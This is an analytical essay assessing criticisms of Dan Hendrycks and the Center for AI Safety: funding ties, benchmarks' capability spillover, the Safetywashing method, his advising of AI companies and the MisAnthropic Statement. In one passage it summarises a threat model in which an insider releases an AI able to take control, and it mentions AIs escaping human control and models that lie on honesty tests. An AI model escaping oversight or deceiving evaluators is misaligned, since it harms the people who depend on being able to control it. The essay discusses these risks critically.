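He has given reasons for keeping his distance from effective altruism. From the start of his doctorate, he found the movement's Bay Area wing intellectually unsatisfying because he thought its members deferred to one another too much and theorized about AI systems when they should have run experiments. He said he worked alongside them because for a long time nobody else was working on AI risk. He also rejects the strongest form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, and thinks people have special obligations to those close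 to them.

Effective altruism has no membership list, so there is no definite answer to whether he is an effective altruist. His denial is believable as a description of his views. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that he owed the movement nothing, which he doesn't appear to claim. The charge that funders buy influence doesn't depend on his beliefs, because a foundation can get what it wants from a grantee who dislikes its philosophy.

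### The essay against utilitarians

Hendrycks had previously kept his distance, but in September 2026 he published an attack. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in AI Frontiers, he argues that utilitarians inside AI companies endanger humanity. He criticizes total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting every sentient being's pleasure and suffering impartially.

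The argument starts from the possibility that AIs may come to feel pleasure, and may get far more of it than humans do from the same electricity. If only total pleasure matters, each unit of power then does more good in a data center than in a human home, and there is no reason to stop diverting power before humans have none left. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently a "utility monster". Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose work helped to found effective altruism, call such AIs "super-beneficiaries". They consider a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks thinks even this compromise shows that utilitarians would choose the AIs over humans if they couldn't have both.

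He grants that perhaps nobody at the companies wants humans to die out, but he worries about trade-offs. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep people in charge, a utilitarian who believes that AIs would make better decisions might see the vote as locking in a worse future, and might release a system able to take control, accepting some risk of extinction. The essay calls this an "insider threat". It proposes that once AI can do most AI research, the government should block utilitarians' influence over the technology. It offers "Eigenism" as an alternative ethics, in which people weigh others' wellbeing by the closeness of their connection.

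This is a mostly fair account of where total utilitarianism can lead, but a weaker prediction of what utilitarians will do. An AI that escapes human control may have no interest in anyone's happiness, including its own, and may feel nothing. A utilitarian who takes those possibilities seriously has strong reasons to keep humans alive and in charge. That is roughly why donors with utilitarian sympathies spent so much on preventing extinction, some of it at CAIS.

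The evidence about particular people is even weaker. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate. The essay also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a central figure in effective altruism, and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Bordelon had used the same two facts in 2023 to suggest that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run, was too close to the industry. Hendrycks can't easily treat a shared house in 2016 as evidence of Amodei's philosophy without accepting that $12.5 million from Karnofsky's old foundation is evidence about CAIS.

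It is hard to describe CAIS as a front for effective altruists in 2026, when it published this essay calling for the state to curb their influence. The essay is much weaker evidence about CAIS in 2022 and 2023, when effective altruists provided most of its funding.

### Industry money on the other side

Safety groups counter that the AI industry pays for much of the outrage about their funding. Most of the evidence comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, so it is not neutral.

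In April 2026 Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, got an email from a "Michael Chen", apparently a bot, asking for comment on an AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* traced the email to an AI-written news site that attacked critics of the industry. The article also linked the site to Targeted Victory, a firm at the center of what it calls OpenAI's $125 million political operation.

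In September, Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were boosting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. He conceded that many safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. Two months later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely" taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. One marked a post as an ad and named Build American AI, a group that doesn't reveal its donors and is connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

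These findings are a good reason to distrust some of the people making the charge against CAIS, but they don't rebut it. A paid influencer can repeat something true, and the grants to CAIS are real. CAIS is also in a poor position to complain about dark money, since its own Action Fund does not publish its donors' names. However, the fund's total spending in 2024 was only about a fiftieth of the $125 million that Model Republic attributes to OpenAI's effort.

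### Whether the money changed CAIS's positions

Hendrycks was working on AI safety before CAIS existed, so grants to CAIS can't have given him his basic views. His views hardened after Open Philanthropy paid its exit grant in October 2023, from a one-sentence warning to a call for an indefinite pause. If later funding had kept those views in place, they should have softened. This evidence is imperfect because most of CAIS's 2024 income is untraceable and the new donors may want the same things as the old ones.

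It is harder to rule out that money affected what CAIS did not say. CAIS's largest early donor had close ties to Anthropic, and CAIS joined a public statement against that company only in November 2026, long after the exit grant. The timing is consistent with the critics' claim, but also with a change in Anthropic's conduct, or in Hendrycks's opinion of it, in the meantime.

Donors can, however, find people who already agree with them and pay for the staff, computers and lobbyists that make those people hard to ignore, so they rarely need to change anyone's mind. This version of the influence charge fits CAIS best. Without FTX and Open Philanthropy, Hendrycks would probably have held the same opinions but been a little-known academic, and Wiener might have called someone else. Whether that is objectionable depends a good deal on disclosure, and the critics' complaint about disclosure is strongest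 against the Action Fund.

None of this helps anyone decide whether SB 1047 was a good bill. Arguments about what the bill would do help, such as Newsom's objection that a threshold based on cost would miss cheaper models that are just as dangerous. That objection would be equally strong if Moskovitz had paid someone to make it.

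## Critics who say it helps the AI companies it warns about

Some of these critics worry about capabilities spillover, where safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. They point to the benchmarks that Hendrycks and CAIS have built. Others object that Hendrycks advised AI companies while running an organisation that warned about them.

### How a benchmark can speed up progress

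A benchmark can help improve AI models, even though it only measures them, because developers use the scores to decide how to build the next one. A company has to choose how large to make the model, what text to train it on and for how long, and it needs a common score to compare the options.

That score often came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks and six colleagues published in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as its predecessor, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter the size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%. DeepMind had worked out this approach by other means, but MMLU made the gain easy for everyone else to see and copy.

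Public scores also let companies rank themselves against each other. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU as the first to beat human experts. Google got that number by sampling 32 answers to each question. Under the usual procedure, Gemini scored 83.7%, behind the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. A company that works this hard to advertise a high score probably also directs some of its engineering toward doing well on the test.

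A benchmark can even become training material. Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, in 2021. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to mark each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems as right or wrong. They trained a second model on those marks and used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. To get more training data, they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set. The system solved 78% of the remaining 500. Several of the OpenAI researchers later worked on o1, the company's first "reasoning" model.

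MATH also came with a large collection of practice problems for training. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a small model trained on these problems did about as well as one 130 times larger that was not trained on them. This is the best evidence for the spillover charge, because the benchmark's creators published a way to make models better at mathematics.

### Before CAIS and since

Hendrycks built both tests as a doctoral student, before CAIS existed, so they count against his judgment more than against the organisation. But CAIS itself made Humanity's Last Exam, with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers. The two organisations offered $500,000 in prizes for hard questions, accepted only those that leading models failed, and ended up with 2,500 questions.

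| Benchmark | Released | Made by CAIS? | Score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | No | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 92.3% (o1, September 2024) |
| MATH | 2021 | No | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 94.8% (o1, September 2024, on the 500-problem subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Yes, with Scale AI | Under 10% (every model tested) | 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with them (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

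MMLU and MATH are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Humanity's Last Exam may be becoming too easy as well, because developers have released stronger models since April.

Rising scores don't show that the tests caused the rise. OpenAI and Google published their own benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, and any large developer can write a private one. Most of the progress came from more computing power, more data and better training methods. Without MMLU, companies would probably have competed over some other general-knowledge test. Any one benchmark therefore probably sped up progress only slightly, though nobody has measured the effect. It is probably larger for MATH than for the others because of the training material.

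It is harder to excuse Humanity's Last Exam on the ground that CAIS didn't know how companies would use it. By 2025 everyone in the field had watched them compete over MMLU for years. That July xAI, which Hendrycks was advising, promoted its Grok 4 launch with the claim that the most expensive version was the first model to reach 50% on the exam. (It used tools and skipped the questions with images.)

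### CAIS's rule and the "Safetywashing" paper

CAIS has a rule against pursuing safety improvements that come from making models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika gave the reasoning in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They argued that companies already have strong incentives to make models smarter, so safety researchers add little by helping and should look for work that improves safety relative to capability.

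To follow the rule, researchers need a way to tell the two apart. Richard Ren and colleagues at CAIS and several universities proposed one in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is their word for presenting progress in general ability as if it were progress in safety.

"Safetywashing" starts with a table of several dozen language models' scores on a set of capability benchmarks, including MMLU. It rescales each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores vary more. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that separates the models most, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is the sum of *w* × *z* over all the benchmarks, where *z* is the model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about three quarters of the variation in the table, so a model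 that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the rest.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then ranked the models twice, by capability and by safety, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 80% with capability, so a developer could improve its score just by training a bigger model. One measure of calibration, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right, had a correlation of only about 20%, so progress on it would be more likely to reflect separate safety work. CAIS's own test of hazardous knowledge had a strongly negative correlation with capability, because more capable models know more about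 making weapons and become less safe unless somebody intervenes.

The method improves on the rule because outsiders can use it to check whether the benchmark for a CAIS-funded safety project mostly tracks general ability. But correlation is a limited guide, because a problem that has shrunk as models grew might stop shrinking, and a safety technique could be useful even if its benchmark correlates with capability.

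It also doesn't address the complaint about Humanity's Last Exam. The critics want to know whether publishing a capability benchmark makes companies go faster, and Ren and colleagues measured only whether scores on safety benchmarks correlate with scores on capability benchmarks. CAIS doesn't present the exam as a safety benchmark, so the exam isn't safetywashing, but for the same reason the rule about safety gains doesn't cover it.

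### The case for measuring capability

CAIS does have a reason for building benchmarks. "Humanity's Last Exam" argues that scientists and policymakers need a common reference point for judging what AI can do. The earlier MATH benchmark is an example. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both MMLU and MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores a year ahead. They expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. Without a fixed test, the size of their error would have been easy to miss.

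Lawmakers would also need such measurements if they replaced SB 1047's cost threshold, which Newsom rejected, with the natural alternative of identifying dangerous models by what they can do. CAIS uses scores in its own warnings as well. In its *AI Safety Newsletter* in July 2026, Hendrycks and a colleague cited recent results as a sign of rapid progress.

A critic could reply that a government can do all this with secret tests, which would deny companies training material. But outsiders couldn't check the questions for errors. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers did their own review and put the figure closer to 18%. Either number is high for a test meant to inform policy, and FutureHouse could find the problem only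 because the questions were public.

On balance, the defense is good, because large developers can measure their own models without CAIS, while legislators and journalists mostly can't. It is weaker for the prizes and leaderboards, which do more for competition than for policy.

### Advising xAI, Scale AI and Meta

Two years before becoming xAI's safety adviser, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Musk would return to building "safe advanced AI", but he didn't expect to be involved, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. His contributor profile for a Singapore AI conference, also titled *Dan Hendrycks*, confirms that he took a symbolic $1 salary and no equity from xAI. In November 2024 he began advising Scale AI, again for $1. He later advised Meta, which had bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

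Hendrycks's $1 salaries answer the suspicion that xAI or Scale bought him, though he handled his stake in Gray Swan less carefully. They don't address the worry about how his name could benefit the companies. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers in 2023, one participant feared that he might give xAI a "tacit endorsement" from the whole field, which could be very harmful. The same person complained that the name "Center for AI Safety" made CAIS sound like the field's headquarters, even though others had done more to build the field, and that outsiders might therefore take Hendrycks's approval for everyone's. Another participant thought "center" meant no more than "institute", which seems right, and doubted that CAIS was using up anyone else's credibility.

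Hendrycks replied that without him xAI would probably have had no safety advice at all, but his critic didn't think that was enough. The value of the advice depended on whether it changed what xAI did or only made the company look responsible, and nobody could tell which in 2023.

In August 2025, xAI published a risk framework that used MASK, an honesty benchmark from CAIS and Scale AI. CAIS's work therefore did reach xAI's official policy, but with a permissive limit that allowed the company to release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the test's cases.

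The launch of Grok 4 a month earlier had gone worse. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" because xAI had released the model without documenting any safety testing, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Hendrycks replied on X that it was "false" to suggest xAI had done none, and said the company had run "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model could help with something like a biological attack. TechCrunch pointed out that xAI hadn't released the results. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI, told the site that the public deserved to see them. xAI published a short safety report the following month.

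This was close to what the critic had feared in 2023. Hendrycks may well have been right about the tests, but he was vouching on behalf of a company he advised for results that nobody outside it could examine. An independent safety advocate would normally have joined Adler in asking for the results.

xAI's reputation for safety did not improve much afterward. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved the company down from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade. That doesn't prove that the advice was useless, because xAI might have done even worse without it, and an adviser can't force a company to listen. It does make it hard to point to xAI as a success for advising from the inside.

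### The MisAnthropic Statement

Hendrycks's advising ended on November 18, 2026. On a panel at the DealBook Summit that day, he called for a pause and accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. Constantin reported that the moderator told the audience Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

CAIS signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* the same day, which appeared on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, or AI that builds better AI, while itself warning that such systems could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

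CAIS at first understated its role in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said it had "joined" a coalition. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) said that CAIS had organised it. Six days later, CAIS's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), confirmed that CAIS had led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS.

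Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19. More than 1,000 had signed by November 24. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Some had little else in common. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside Émile Torres, a longtime critic of effective altruism, and leaders of PauseAI. Hendrycks said they shared a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

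The accusation about weakened pledges has the best support. CAIS pointed to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized the change as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But they made the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, who cares more about AI's present harms than about extinction, thought Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited its business.

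Anthropic warns about a technology it sells. Its filing for the share sale listed "existential risks to humanity" among more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The sale raised more than $81 billion. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so this disclosure alone is weak evidence of hypocrisy. CAIS's stronger point is that Anthropic also presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

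The evidence on lobbying is mixed. CAIS says, with some direct experience, that Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove the new state agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to sue before a disaster. The legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while its largest rivals opposed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) even said that no lab had pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic could have pushed for regulation and still shaped the rules to suit itself, but CAIS's description omits that support.

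Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Two months earlier, it had claimed to have the "strongest safeguards" in response to a different warning, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The usual defense of companies like Anthropic is that nobody can stop the race, so it is better for careful people to be in front. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who signed the statement, addressed that defense under his username, So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He wasn't sure it was wrong, but he argued that anyone who builds superintelligence for this reason has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. Anthropic could point out that it proposed an industry-wide slowdown in June, which the Center for AI Safety covered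 at the time.

### Why Anthropic and not its rivals

Anthropic's defenders can object to the statement because its leading organiser, Hendrycks, was advising competitors until the day it came out, and Devin Kim, CAIS's president since June, came from xAI. Hendrycks's resignation a few hours beforehand doesn't do much to answer this, because CAIS must have drafted the text and approached the prominent signatories while he was still an adviser.

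The choice of Anthropic as the target makes this look worse. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI failed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement, which is consistent with the ranking because the best company in a bad field may still be unsafe. CAIS says it singled out Anthropic because no rival sells itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to criticize Anthropic's advertising, but a poor one for Hendrycks to have defended xAI's testing in 2025 and then led a campaign against Anthropic, whose researcher had complained about that testing.

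Still, there is little sign that he was trying to help his former clients. He had no equity in xAI to protect, the statement's introduction also accuses Anthropic's "rivals" of racing toward superintelligence, and the pause he demanded that day would stop xAI and Meta too. He could have removed most of the suspicion by resigning before CAIS began work on the statement and publishing an equally blunt account of what he had seen at the companies he advised.
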